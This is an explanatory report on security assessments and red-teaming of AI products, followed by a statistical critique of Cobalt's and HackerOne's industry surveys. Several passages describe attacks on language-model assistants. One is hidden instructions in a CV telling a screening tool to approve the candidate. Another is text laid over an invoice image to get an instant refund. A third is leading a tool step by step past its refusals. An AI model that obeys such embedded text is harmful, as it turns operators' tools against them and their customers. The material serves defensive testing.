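# Security assessments of AI products and the funding of human red-teaming

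## What a security assessment of an AI product consists of

An AI security assessment is a planned examination of an AI system for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. They include chatbots, coding assistants and "agents", which can also look up records, send messages or pay out money. Companies assess both the products they build and those they buy, using their own staff or hired specialists. Assessments range from a questionnaire completed in an afternoon to a simulated break-in lasting months.

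The term "security assessment" covers all of that, which makes survey answers hard to interpret. In Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), for example, 66% of organisations reported "regular security assessments, including penetration testing" of products with generative AI. Cobalt sells penetration tests, but a firm that only scans its chatbot every quarter could fairly answer yes.

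### Four kinds of assessment

A document review takes the least human effort. A consultant or someone from the company's security team reads the design, questions the developers and checks how they have configured the system. *AI Security Testing*, a service page from the consultancy Kroll, lists a survey in which developers describe the model, its training data and its components, because an outside tester cannot reach some of those parts. A short review can be done in half a day, the time that the security company Snyk allots to design review and planning before it tests a single AI agent. A review can show that an assistant has permissions it does not need, but not whether someone could trick the assistant.

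In an automated scan, software runs a set of prepared checks without a person steering each one. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes security standards, describes this as a check for known weaknesses that goes no further, though a person sometimes sorts out the false alarms. A scanner for AI products sends a stock of hostile prompts and grades the replies. Once an engineer has set it up, it can run every night. The British government's guidance for its own online services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, recommends automating as much testing as possible to find basic flaws, and adding exploratory testing to find flaws that a more advanced attacker would exploit. Some newer tools adapt as they test. Respan (2026), which sells one, describes software that first profiles an agent and changes tactics after a refusal.

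A penetration test, or pentest, is a time-limited, authorised attempt to find and exploit as many weaknesses as possible in a defined system. CIS explains that testers, unlike a scan, exploit the weaknesses to see how far an attacker could get and which data or business process would suffer. This takes skilled people, and time, resources and skills constrain what a test can establish, according to the definition from the US standards institute NIST, reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*. Snyk quotes four or nine days of testing for a single AI agent, usually in a test environment that the customer provides. The kickoff, design review, final presentation and a retest of the fixes bring the total to six and a half or eleven and a half days.

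An assessment gives a company a list of proven weaknesses in one system at one time. It is a poor substitute for looking after the system every day. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) comparing a pentest to a financial audit, in which outsiders check that the finance team's daily work is good enough.

A red-team operation is an authorised attack exercise that pursues a goal as a real adversary would, and usually tests whether the defenders notice. The NIST text on ATO Pathways allows for technical attacks and for deceiving staff by email, telephone or in person. These operations are long. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US government's cyber-security agency, CISA, describes one in which the agency's red team worked for about three months, first trying to get in and stay hidden, then trying to provoke a response.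 Another CISA operation ran for about eight months in 2023, including three spent working with the defenders.

Two CISA red-team operations from 2026 show what testers learn from the extra months. The agency attacked two organisations at the same time with nearly identical methods. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) summarises the results for water companies. The red team eventually took full control of both networks. One organisation never noticed, while the other, a water utility, isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. A list of technical flaws would have made the two organisations look much more alike than they were. Neither target was an AI product, though, and most of what security professionals know about red-team operations comes from ordinary networks like these. Some financial firms must undergo a supervised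 version of these operations, called threat-led penetration testing.

### Two meanings of "red team"

In the older meaning, a red team is the group that carries out such an operation. With generative AI, the term came to be used more loosely. AI red-teaming is adversarial testing of a model or product for security or safety failures, and often involves no network, secrecy or defenders. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is AI Red Teaming?* contrasts traditional red teams, which target servers, accounts and physical access, with AI red teams, which test how a system behaves when somebody manipulates it.

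The second meaning also mixes two subjects. Cobalt distinguishes AI security, which means protecting the system from attack and unauthorised access, from AI safety, which means the system behaves properly and does not produce harmful or biased output. Theft of customer records through a chatbot is a security failure, while dangerous medical advice that a chatbot gives a customer without any attack is a safety failure. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* treats AI red-teaming as a blend of the two, and the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) classes the whole activity as safety in its title.

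Sellers of testing do not agree on the vocabulary either. 7ASecurity's *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026) keeps the older distinction, in which an AI pentest looks for every weakness and an AI red team simulates a targeted attack to test detection and response. According to a post on the site of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, a penetration test of AI "can also be referred to as" AI red-teaming. So when a manager ticks a box for red-teaming on a questionnaire that doesn't define the term, nobody can tell whether the work was two people trying to make a chatbot swear, a two-week pentest, or a three-month covert operation.

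The nearest thing to a common procedure comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists and guides many security teams use as a baseline. OWASP (2025) issued its first guide to red-teaming generative AI in January 2025. *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (OWASP, 2026) followed on 20 October 2026. It covers security, safety and robustness together, in eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a vendor that contributed to the manual, described the July draft in more detail. In that draft, testers agree on aims and rules, work out what kind of model they face, and map every point where somebody could influence it. They then attack, check whether a compromise outlasts a single chat session, and measure what data it exposed. Finally, they score the results and turn each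 successful attack into a test that developers can rerun and a monitoring rule for defenders. Despite the manual's title, the procedure described is closer to a thorough pentest than to an operation against unsuspecting defenders.

### Why language models are hard to test

A conventional program normally does the same thing each time it receives the same input, but a language model may not, because its replies usually involve chance. One failed attack therefore proves little. If an attack works on 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten tries have about an 18% chance of finding the flaw (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and a hundred tries have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). This is why the manual's scoring, as NeuralTrust describes it, includes an attack success rate and a measure called pass@k, which in this setting is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The need for repetition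 is also a good argument for automation, since few companies want to pay a consultant to repeat the same attack a hundred times.

A deeper difficulty is that instructions and data reach the model through one channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, contrasts this with SQL injection, an old website flaw in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. Developers can prevent SQL injection by marking the input as data, which the database will never run as a command. Language models have no such marking. They receive the developer's rules, the customer's message and the contents of an attached file as one stream of text to continue. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, and advises designers to limit the damage instead.

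Prompt injection is an attack in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The attacker does not have to be the person typing. In David C's example, a recruiting tool reads CVs, one of which contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate. Indirect prompt injection of this kind gives testers much more to check, because every web page, email and document the product reads could carry an attack.

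An assessment also considers how much damage an attacker could do. If a chatbot can only produce text, the worst it can do is say something it should not. Once it can call other software, David C argues, the worst case becomes whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Two further classes of weakness can lead to such damage. Excessive agency means that an assistant can take damaging actions because its developers gave it more functions, permissions or independence than the job requires. Respan gives the example of an add-on that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send email from it. Insecure output handling means that other software accepts the model's output without checking it, so a manipulated reply can run as code in a browser or on a server. OWASP has since renamed this class "improper output handling", and both names appear in test reports.

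All three classes appear in the Top 10 for LLM Applications, the ranking of risks that OWASP (2026) updated on 3 August 2026. Prompt injection stayed first, excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. For the first time, the ranking draws on incidents as well as opinion. According to Respan, the project collected 7,714 incidents, sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail, and gave them a quarter of the weight, with the rest going to a vote of practitioners. By incident count alone, prompt injection would not make the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight it so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would look the same if practitioners overrated the danger. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities*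 (2026) mentions more than 100 assessments in 2025 alone and says that the company's testing frequently found prompt injection. However, Kroll sells the tests, and its findings don't show that criminals are exploiting the weakness.

Finally, an AI product can keep changing after it is tested. A company's assistant may behave differently after the supplier updates the model, even if the company hasn't changed its own code. *H1 LLM Application Pentest* describes HackerOne's product as a "point-in-time" assessment, and a model update can make the results of such an assessment out of date.

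### One assistant, three tests

Take an invented case. An online shop has a customer-service assistant that chats with customers, looks up their orders, views photographs of damaged goods and pays refunds below £100 without asking anyone. After each chat it writes a summary on a page for the support staff. The shop does not know it, but six things are wrong:

- The chat page uses an outdated web component with a published flaw.
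- The assistant sometimes drops its rules when a customer firmly tells it to.
- The order lookup works for any order number, whoever is asking.
- Writing inside a photograph can sway the refund decision.
- The staff page displays the assistant's summaries without checking them for code.
- Nobody watches the refund total at weekends.

A scan would catch the outdated component. If it repeated its prompts enough times, it would also catch the dropped rules and could report how often they fail. It would probably miss the order lookup, since a reply containing an address looks normal unless the tester knows whose address it is. A simple scanner that grades only the words of a reply can also misjudge refunds, raising an alarm when the assistant only claims to have paid and missing cases where money has actually moved. Cobalt says scanners often have trouble with flaws that depend on context. It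 has an interest in saying so, and the remark applies more to a fixed list of prompts than to newer adaptive tools.

Pentesters with a week or two would open two customer accounts and try to read one customer's orders from the other. They would also try the photographs and follow the summaries through to the staff page. Kroll reports getting a retailer's refund system to approve a claim immediately, without manual review, by laying text over the image of an invoice. The testers would probably list the first five flaws in their report and rate each for severity. They would not mention the weekends, because they would have tested a copy of the system with no real money and no finance department behind it.

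A red team would start from a goal, such as getting £10,000 in refunds without being stopped. It might use the photographs, or ignore the assistant and persuade a support worker by telephone. When somebody in accounts asks about the total, the shop learns how long its staff took to notice, which it could not have learned from either of the other tests. It learns nothing about the order lookup or the staff page, because the team didn't need them. For a shop that has never run a pentest, the red-team operation would be an expensive way to find one weakness out of several.

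### The four things surveys measure

Survey questions about AI testing cover four different quantities: whether an organisation tests at all, how often it tests, how many of its AI systems it tests, and what it spends on human testers. An organisation can rank high on one and low on another. Suppose a company runs ten AI products. It scans one of them, an assistant, every month, pays for one pentest of it a year, and doesn't test the other nine. The company does test, either monthly or yearly depending on whether the respondent counts scans as tests. Its coverage, the share of its AI systems that it tests, is 10%. Its spending on human testers is one short contract a year.

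Cobalt's 66% indicates whether firms test and, through the word "regular", loosely how often. It does not measure coverage, which is hard to report even for an honest firm. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* advises companies to begin by identifying every AI system they operate, and a firm that has not done this cannot know what percentage of its systems it has tested. Surveys measure spending least directly, often by asking about needs and plans. A manager can want stronger testing, and even plan a red-team operation, without having a budget for it. A larger testing budget may also go on software licences rather than extra testers.

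## Cobalt's surveys of 2025 and 2026 on testing and red-team plans

Cobalt paid for two surveys, in 2025 and 2026, each of about 450 security professionals. The share reporting regular assessments of their AI products rose from 66% in the first to 77% in the second, which gives some support to the idea that testing has spread. The best-known figures on human testers also come from the second survey, in which 60% of respondents said they needed stronger testing of language models and 42% planned to increase human-led red-team operations. Cobalt treats the difference as a shortfall in human testing, but this is much harder to establish because the two percentages don't show how many people gave the first answer without the second.

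### Who answered

The research firm Emerald Research ran both surveys for Cobalt. In early 2025, it surveyed 450 practitioners, managers and executives. Cobalt used their answers in two reports, a general one on penetration testing in April and its report on language models in June. The following year, Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) appeared in April with a sample of 450, and Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) followed in June with a sample of 455. Several results in the two 2026 reports are identical to the percentage point, so both almost certainly use the same survey, whose sample size Cobalt rounded in April.

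Cobalt calls its 2026 survey "double-blind" and says half the respondents were leaders and half were practitioners. Double-blind usually means that respondents don't know who is paying for the survey and the client doesn't know who responded. Respondents are therefore less likely to have answered to please Cobalt, but Cobalt still chose which answers to put in its press releases.

The 2025 sample probably had a similar balance of seniority. That year, 76% of leaders and 68% of practitioners and managers named attacks related to generative AI as a top risk. The overall figure was 72%, halfway between the two, which suggests that the groups were about equal in size. A shift in seniority is therefore unlikely to explain much of the change between the two years.

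The 2026 sample also included some Cobalt customers, who should be more likely than others to report regular testing because their firms already buy pentests. The survey answers have had little outside scrutiny. Cobalt did give data to an independent analyst, the Cyentia Institute, but according to the methodology note in Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, those data were records of its pentests, which were separate from the survey.

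Cobalt paid for both surveys and sells the services they cover, pentests and red-teaming by a network of about 500 testers. There is no sign that it invented or altered any answers. The problems arose mostly when Cobalt and the trade press turned the answers into headlines.

### The main results

Six results can be compared between the two years. The 2025 figure for hybrid testing, in which automation provides breadth and people handle critical systems, is calculated from the 22-point rise that Cobalt reported in 2026.

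| Share of respondents who | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| are adding generative AI to their products or services | 98% | 97% |
| regularly assess the security of those products | 66% | 77% |
| feel well equipped for the security implications of AI | 64% | 51% |
| want a "strategic pause" to strengthen defences | 48% | 61% |
| support fully automated security testing | 29% | 9% |
| prefer hybrid testing | 25% | 47% |

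Testing rose by 11 points while confidence fell by 13. Tests may have revealed problems people had not known about, in which case the fall is a good sign, or AI products may have multiplied faster than the teams protecting them. The surveys can't show which explanation is right. Confidence also depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2025, 81% of security leaders were confident in their firm's overall security, 74% of respondents were confident about adapting to generative AI, and only 64% felt equipped for *all* its security implications.

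The wish for a pause also needs careful interpretation. In 2025 the alternative answer was that the firm could defend itself effectively without one, which 52% of respondents chose. Neither answer fit well for a respondent who thought that defences were inadequate but a pause was impossible. Cobalt itself calls the wish unrealistic, given the pressure on firms to adopt AI.

Other results exist only for 2026, when 82% of respondents said they were putting significantly more effort into AI security and 78% had seen automated tools miss serious flaws. Security budgets had grown significantly at 33% of organisations and slightly at another 50%.

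Asked about security incidents involving AI, 19% of respondents said their organisation had had one, 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer, which leaves 44% who said no. "One in five" is therefore a minimum if those who said yes were right, and nobody knows how much higher the true figure is.

Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) also breaks down the incidents by type. The most common, at 44%, is "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. Two other categories follow at 41% each. These percentages are based on only about 86 people (19% of 455). Cobalt calls shadow AI the leading cause of AI security incidents, but it leads by only three respondents, 38 to 35.

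### Has regular testing spread?

The rise from 66% to 77% is larger than chance would normally produce. If both samples had been random draws from all security professionals, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 450 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 455) ≈ 0.058,

or about 6 points. The true rise would then probably lie between 5 and 17 points.

Neither sample was random, and the formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for bias from who agrees to answer security surveys or from the inclusion of Cobalt customers. The customers alone are unlikely to explain the whole rise, though. If there were none in the 2025 sample, every customer in the 2026 sample tested regularly, and everyone else still tested at the 2025 rate of 66%, customers would have to make up about a third of the 2026 sample to raise the total to 77%. A smaller group could still explain part of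 the rise.

One reason to expect some real growth is that customers increasingly ask for proof. Bright Defense's *Confidence in Automated Pen Testing Drops to 9%* (2026), a security company's account of Cobalt's results, puts customers requesting third-party pentest reports at 61%, up 13 points in a year. Cobalt also found that 53% of organisations now run testing as a continuous programme, while 40% test mainly to comply with rules. Firms that sell software to customers who ask for proof have good reason both to test and to say that they do.

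The level of testing is less certain than the trend. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025), the press release for the April 2025 report, says that 95% of firms had pentested their generative AI applications within the past year. Yet only 66% of respondents in the same year's survey reported regular assessments "including penetration testing". These figures can both be true if many firms had run a single pentest and didn't count it as regular.

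On that reading, 66 of every 100 firms regularly assess the security of their AI products, and 95 have pentested an AI application in the past year. At least 29 of the 34 firms without regular assessments must therefore have commissioned or carried out such a pentest, although Cobalt described this third of firms as a blind spot. Perhaps the 95% refers to a narrower group, such as firms that already run AI applications, but that would exclude few respondents, since 98% were adding generative AI to their products. Some respondents may also have counted work as a pentest that Cobalt's own testers would not.

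The 2025 report on language models also has an incorrect heading, "Only one-third of respondents are conducting regular testing of their AI deployments". According to the text beneath it, one-third are *not* doing so, and later pages give the 66% who are. SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025), a trade-press account of the April report, also gives 66% as the share assessing regularly. Anyone who compared the heading with the 2026 result would wrongly conclude that testing had more than doubled in a year.

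Cobalt made the same kind of mistake in the press release. It wrote in the subheading that about two-thirds of security professionals "aren't ready" for generative AI, but reported in the text that 64% said they were well equipped. The unready share was 36%. Both mistakes swap the majority and the minority, making the market look less prepared than respondents said it was. The mistakes look careless, but they suit Cobalt's interests as a company that sells preparation.

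Results for single industries deserve even less weight. In education, Cobalt reported that 33% of respondents tested regularly, 67% worried about leaks of training data and 100% worried about bias. These are all multiples of a third, as they would be if three people had answered. Six or nine people could produce the same percentages, but a sample that small would hardly support Cobalt's conclusion that the sector overestimates its own security.

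### The retreat from full automation

Cobalt's case for human testers depends on the fall in support for full automation. If security teams no longer believe software can do the testing alone, a need for better testing suggests that they need more people.

It isn't quite clear what fell from 29% to 9%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* (2026) describes organisations "relying entirely on AI automation", which would be a practice. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) describes an attitude, "openness to purely autonomous pentesting". Cobalt's page for the survey mentions a preferred approach, and a preference seems the most likely meaning. A firm can be open to a method it has never used, so a fall in openness doesn't show that any firm replaced a scanner with a person.

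Infosecurity Magazine reports that support for hybrid testing and the use of automation in low-risk settings both rose by 22 points to 47%, but Bright Defense gives 44% for low-risk settings. The lower figure fits better if respondents chose one of three answers, because full automation (9%), a hybrid (47%) and automation for low-risk work only (44%) add up to exactly 100%. OODA Loop's *AI Decline?* (2026), a summary of another press account, mentions the same three positions.

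The changes over the year support the same conclusion. If respondents could pick only one answer, gains and losses must cancel out. Full automation lost 20 points and the hybrid gained 22, so low-risk automation must have lost about 2, going from 46% to 44%, and cannot also have gained 22. The second 47% could be correct if respondents could pick several answers, but then the total of 100 would be a coincidence. A simpler explanation is that somebody mixed up two similar answers, since Cobalt describes the hybrid as automation for less critical systems and people for critical ones.

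If the survey offered three answers, they all included some automation, so respondents could not choose testing by people alone. Support would then have moved from "software can do everything" to "software can do part of it". Bright Defense rightly warns against concluding from the 9% that the other 91% reject AI tools.

Cobalt found that 78% of security teams had experienced critical false negatives from automated tools, meaning that the tools failed to report critical flaws that were present. The figure is based on experience, which makes it more useful than a preference, but it is easy to misread. It counts teams, not vulnerabilities, so it includes both a team that discovered one missed flaw after 500 scans and a team whose scanner misses half of all flaws. Bright Defense is therefore wrong to call it, at one point, a "critical-vulnerability miss rate".

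The 78% figure is also not a comparison of software with people. Human testers miss flaws too, and a survey about flaws missed by pentests might also produce a large percentage. The answers reflect tools that respondents had used by early 2026, before that year's later models. A fair comparison requires people and software to attack the same systems, which an opinion survey cannot do.

### The 18-point gap, step by step

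The 60% of organisations that said they needed better testing may not include all of the 42% that planned more red-teaming. The 18-point difference is therefore not necessarily the share that need better testing but won't pay people to do it.

If 60 of every 100 respondents report the need and 42 plan the increase, then between 18 and 58 report the need but don't plan the increase. The number is 18 if all 42 planners are among the 60 who report the need. It is 58 if all 40 respondents who report no need plan the increase, because the other two planners must then come from the 60.

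| Out of 100 respondents | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Need better testing and plan more red-teaming | 42 | 2 |
| Need better testing but plan no more red-teaming | 18 | 58 |
| Report no need but plan more red-teaming | 0 | 40 |
| Report neither | 40 | 0 |

Both columns fit the published percentages, but the share of those with a need who have no plan to increase red-teaming is 30% in the first and 97% in the second. Cobalt could determine the actual percentage with a cross-tabulation, which counts how many respondents gave each combination of answers.

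The second column describes a strange case in which nearly all the firms planning more red-teaming see no need for better testing. If the two answers were unrelated, the group would be 60% of 58%, or about 35% of respondents. People who feel the need are probably somewhat more likely to plan the increase, which would put the group between 18% and 35%. That is a guess about behaviour, though, and the published figures don't rule out a share as high as 58%.

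Sampling error is a smaller concern. If the 455 respondents had been chosen at random, the 18-point difference would have a margin of error of between 4 and 9 points, depending on how many respondents gave both answers. So more people probably report the need than plan the increase.

That doesn't necessarily mean red teams are underfunded, because "plan to increase" measures a change rather than a level of funding. A bank that intends to keep its twelve full-time red-teamers would fall among the 58% planning no increase, while a small software firm planning its first red-team operation would fall among the 42%, even though the bank's red team is better funded. A planned increase could also mean anything from one extra exercise to ten new staff.

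The two answers also concern different things, because a red-team operation is only one way of getting stronger tests. A firm that has never pentested its AI assistant could sensibly buy two weeks of pentesting, a tool that repeats hostile prompts every night, or a course for its developers. It would count towards the 60% but not the 42%, although it was meeting its need. The survey question was about "red team operations", in Infosecurity Magazine's wording. Cobalt called this "the human-led practice best positioned to deliver" better testing, but respondents may well disagree.

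### The case for Cobalt's reading

Cobalt's argument would be stronger if it started with how these flaws are found. Getting an assistant to break its rules often takes a conversation, in which a tester tries something, studies the refusal and changes approach. In one case in the 2025 report, a financial analysis tool refused direct requests for restricted data until a pentester led it through intermediate steps. To find such a flaw, a tester has to guess how the model is likely to reason and know what the tool should not be able to reach, which a fixed scanner cannot do.

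Most security teams had seen automated tools miss serious flaws, and nearly half wanted people to test critical systems. If the same teams report a need for better testing of language models, many of them probably mean testing led by people. Only 42% plan more red-teaming, so even if all of them are among those reporting the need, nearly a third of that group have no such plans.

Planned increases may still be informative, even though they don't show how much red-teaming a firm already does, because almost every firm in the survey was adding AI to its products. If the number of products doubles and the red team stays the same size, it can give each product only half as much attention. A firm in that position that plans no increase will have thinner coverage, so even the bank with twelve red-teamers may be falling behind.

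Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, says in Cobalt (2026) that budgets are finite and that critical applications get thorough testing, while "Everything else gets a scanner, or gets nothing". He is announcing a product, but his description is believable, and it implies that money limits how much gets tested. The 2025 report also listed slow-moving security budgets among the reasons serious AI flaws stayed unfixed.

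This argument is reasonable and may be true of many firms, but it lacks evidence that respondents with the need would use red-team operations to meet it if they had the money. The same survey and Cobalt's other publications suggest several reasons why they might not.

Firms may already know of more flaws than they can repair. In Cobalt's own test records, customers had fixed only 38% of high-risk findings in AI applications. A manager with many open findings might reasonably pay developers to fix them before paying testers to find more. Cobalt quotes Ollmann as saying that poor repair rates are largely due to problems inside the models, which security professionals often cannot fix directly. More testing can still help such a firm by showing which data and tools to keep away from the model, but it helps less once the firm knows this.

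A second possibility is that firms want different testers more than extra ones. *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap*, another Cobalt survey, found that only 36% of security leaders were fully satisfied with traditional pentesting providers, and 23% complained that testers lacked specialised knowledge of modern systems. A firm that replaces a general pentester with someone who understands language models improves its testing without necessarily doing more of it. Scarcity could also matter, since firms may be unable to find as many people who know how to attack AI agents as they plan to hire.

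Firms may also expect software to do more of the testing, as Cobalt evidently does. It launched Autonomous Pentest on 23 July 2026, four weeks after publishing the survey on the retreat from full automation. An AI system maps an application, chooses tools and attempts the attacks, while a human pentester reviews the plan, sets the limits and authorises the testing. Cobalt (2026) promises findings within 24 hours. The launch is consistent with the survey, since a person directs each test and Cobalt still recommends human-led pentests for AI and language-model applications. But it shows that a company with good reason to sell human hours saw demand for tests that use fewer of them. A customer who bought the product would get stronger testing but would have no reason to report a plan for more human-led red-team operations.

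Cobalt's *Majority of Security Leaders Say Traditional Pentesting Can't Keep Pace* (2026) announces research by the analyst firm Omdia, which surveyed 400 IT and security professionals in North America. The research is in tension with Cobalt's own interpretation, because people who think periodic human testing is too slow may want continuous testing with a smaller role for people. The 60% who need something stronger could easily include them.

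### What the surveys reveal about money

The survey's budget question comes closer to measuring funding than the 60% and 42% figures do. In response, 33% of organisations reported significant budget growth in the past year and 50% reported a smaller rise. In April 2026, Cobalt took this as proof that security leaders were "funding" pentesting as well as praising it. By June, it was warning about the gap in human-led work.

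Both figures could be right, because organisations can spend a larger budget on something other than red teams. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 83 − 42 = 41% worked for organisations whose budgets had grown but that planned no increase in human-led red-team operations. These organisations may have had other priorities, or the growth may have been too small to matter. The answers also cover different periods, since the budget growth had already happened and the red-teaming was only planned.

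It is unclear which budgets grew, because Cobalt describes them in two ways. In its press release, Cobalt refers to security budgets, which could include everything from firewalls to staff training. It later describes the same result, rounded to eight in ten, as growth in *offensive* security budgets, meaning money for finding weaknesses by attacking. The second version would be much stronger evidence that spending on testing is rising, but neither separates spending on human testers from spending on software licences.

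The answers on effort and budgets come closer than the 18-point gap to showing that funding lags behind demand, because they cover both reported work and reported money. Some 82% were putting significantly more effort into AI security, while only 33% had seen significant budget growth. If the same people answered both questions, between 49% and 67% reported a significant rise in effort without a significant rise in budget. Some of these teams will have moved people over from older work, and many had a small budget increase. The answers concern AI security in general, so the human testers' share of the work remains unknown.

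Cobalt also reports that organisations with continuous testing programmes fix 45% of critical findings within three days, against 10% for those that test mainly for compliance. It attributes the difference to "structure, not spending". The two groups probably differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that a better programme alone would speed up repairs. But if Cobalt is right, a larger testing budget would do little for a slow organisation until it changed how it handled the results.

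### Leaders and practitioners

All these percentages combine the answers of leaders and practitioners, who can disagree sharply about the same kind of fact. Many organisations set deadlines for fixing flaws, often in a service-level agreement. In the 2026 survey, 57% of leaders but only 15% of practitioners believed that their organisation consistently met these deadlines. When asked whether meeting them was a struggle, 37% of leaders and 77% of practitioners said yes.

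The 42-point difference between leaders and practitioners is too large to be sampling error, since the margin would be about 8 points with about 227 people in each group. The two groups may have worked for different companies, which could explain part of the gap but is very unlikely to explain all of it. More likely, executives see summaries while practitioners see the overdue tickets. Practitioners also have some reason to be pessimistic, since 78% of them expected the security team to be blamed for an AI incident.

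Cobalt describes the 57% as "security leaders" on the page for the June report but as "C-suite executives" in the April press release. These groups differ because the 2025 survey counted both top executives and the people one level below them as leaders.

The split between leaders and practitioners matters for the red-team figures because leaders are better placed to know about plans and budgets, and practitioners about gaps in testing. The average of 57% and 15% is 36%, which describes neither group, and the 60% and 42% could be averages of the same kind. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of practitioners and 40% of leaders saw a need for stronger testing, while 24% of practitioners and 60% of leaders knew of a plan for more red-teaming. If the two groups were the same size, the totals would be 60% and 42%. Among leaders, though, plans would exceed the perceived need by 20 points, and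 the whole shortfall would come from practitioners, some of whom had not heard about next year's budget.

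## HackerOne's 2026 survey on how much of their AI firms test

Cobalt's 77% counts firms that regularly test their AI products, even if they test only a few of them. HackerOne instead asked about coverage, the share of its AI systems that a firm tests. In its early 2026 survey, 66% of security leaders at large companies said their firms formally tested at least 61% of their AI systems. About a third of the firms therefore leave 40% or more untested. HackerOne also links low coverage to more incidents and higher repair costs, but the evidence for those links is much weaker.

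### Who answered, and what counts as a test

HackerOne runs bug bounties, in which companies pay outside researchers for each valid flaw they report. It also sells AI red-teaming and penetration tests, so it gains when firms decide they test too little. In January and February, HackerOne (2026) surveyed security leaders at organisations in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and Germany with revenue of at least $250 million. Gautam's *Advancing AI Red Teaming* puts the sample at 303 people, of whom 37% worked in technology and 16% in banking, finance or insurance.

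HackerOne surveyed only people who help track, manage or test their organisation's AI systems. These people should know the answers, but the rule excludes firms where nobody does this work, so the survey probably overstates coverage among large firms. It provides no evidence about small ones. HackerOne's account of its method doesn't give the share of respondents who were customers. All 99 respondents to its 2025 survey of organisations represented customers, according to Singh and Bozdemir's *From Guardrails to Proof*.

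The phrase "formally test" is as vague as Cobalt's "regular security assessments". Gautam reports that fewer than half of security teams continuously test for prompt injection, which suggests much of the testing is occasional or looks for other things. But a firm that hires people to attack its chatbot once a year would also count as not testing continuously. None of these figures separates human-led from automated testing.

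The 66% figure only loosely limits average coverage. If those firms each tested exactly 61% of their systems and the others tested none, the average would be 40%. If they tested everything and the others tested 60%, the average would be 86%.

Some firms may not know how many AI systems they have, since only 55% of respondents said they fully tracked shadow AI (AI used without the firm's approval). If the same people answered both questions, between 21% and 55% of firms both test most of their systems and fully track shadow AI. The rest of the 66% that reported testing most of their systems could be testing a smaller share than they reported.

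### Where "89% lack comprehensive testing" came from

In HackerOne's survey, 89% of leaders at firms with low coverage reported an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year. Williams (2026) reports this result in a trade-press article, *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap*, but also writes that 89% of organisations lack comprehensive testing for AI systems. The second claim is probably a mistake, because HackerOne uses the 89% figure for the first.

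HackerOne's headline, "89% of Organizations that Lack Testing Report More Frequent AI-Related Attacks", may have caused the confusion. It is inaccurate because the firms that "lack testing" may test up to 60% of their systems, and 89% is the share of them that had any attack or vulnerability, however often.

HackerOne's announcement doesn't define "comprehensive" testing. The closest thing is a group of firms that test 91% or more of their AI systems. It may be that 89% of firms fall short of that level and only about 33 of the 303 reach it, but then the same number would have appeared twice by coincidence.

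### The 28-point gap

Of the firms HackerOne surveyed, 94% ran more AI systems than a year earlier and 66% tested at least 61% of their systems. HackerOne subtracts the second figure from the first to get an "AI Security Gap" of 28 percentage points. The first figure measures whether the number of systems grew, and the second measures whether testing coverage reached a fixed level. A bank that went from 50 systems to 51 and tests all of them adds as much to the first figure as a firm that went from 5 to 50 and tests none.

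An invented example shows how the gap can widen while testing improves. Ten firms each have ten AI systems at the end of the first year. Six test seven systems each, and the other four test two each. In the second year, every firm adds two systems. Seven firms test nine of their twelve systems, and the other three test six.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that added AI systems during the year | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
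| Firms that test at least 61% of their systems | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| "Gap" between the two | 10 points | 30 points |
| Systems tested | 50 of 100 | 81 of 120 |
| Coverage of all systems | 50% | 67.5% |

The gap triples even though coverage rises by more than a third and every firm tests more systems than before. The gap can also shrink without any increase in testing. If only 70% of firms in HackerOne's survey had added AI systems, it would have been 4 points.

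The 28 is valid only as a minimum. Since 94% of firms added AI systems and 34% tested 60% or less of their AI, between 28% and 34% must have added systems while leaving a large part of their AI untested. HackerOne's *The Expanding AI Attack Surface* defines the gap more simply, counting every firm that tests 60% or less of its AI. That definition puts "more than a third" of firms in the gap, and it describes the problem better than the subtraction does.

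### Do firms that test more have fewer incidents?

Across the whole survey, 84% of leaders reported at least one AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year, compared with 89% in the low-coverage group. The rate r for everyone else follows from these figures:

0.34 × 89% + 0.66 × r = 84%, so r ≈ 81%.

The two groups differ by about 8 points. With 103 firms in one and 200 in the other, the margin of error is also about 8 points, so chance could only just explain the difference.

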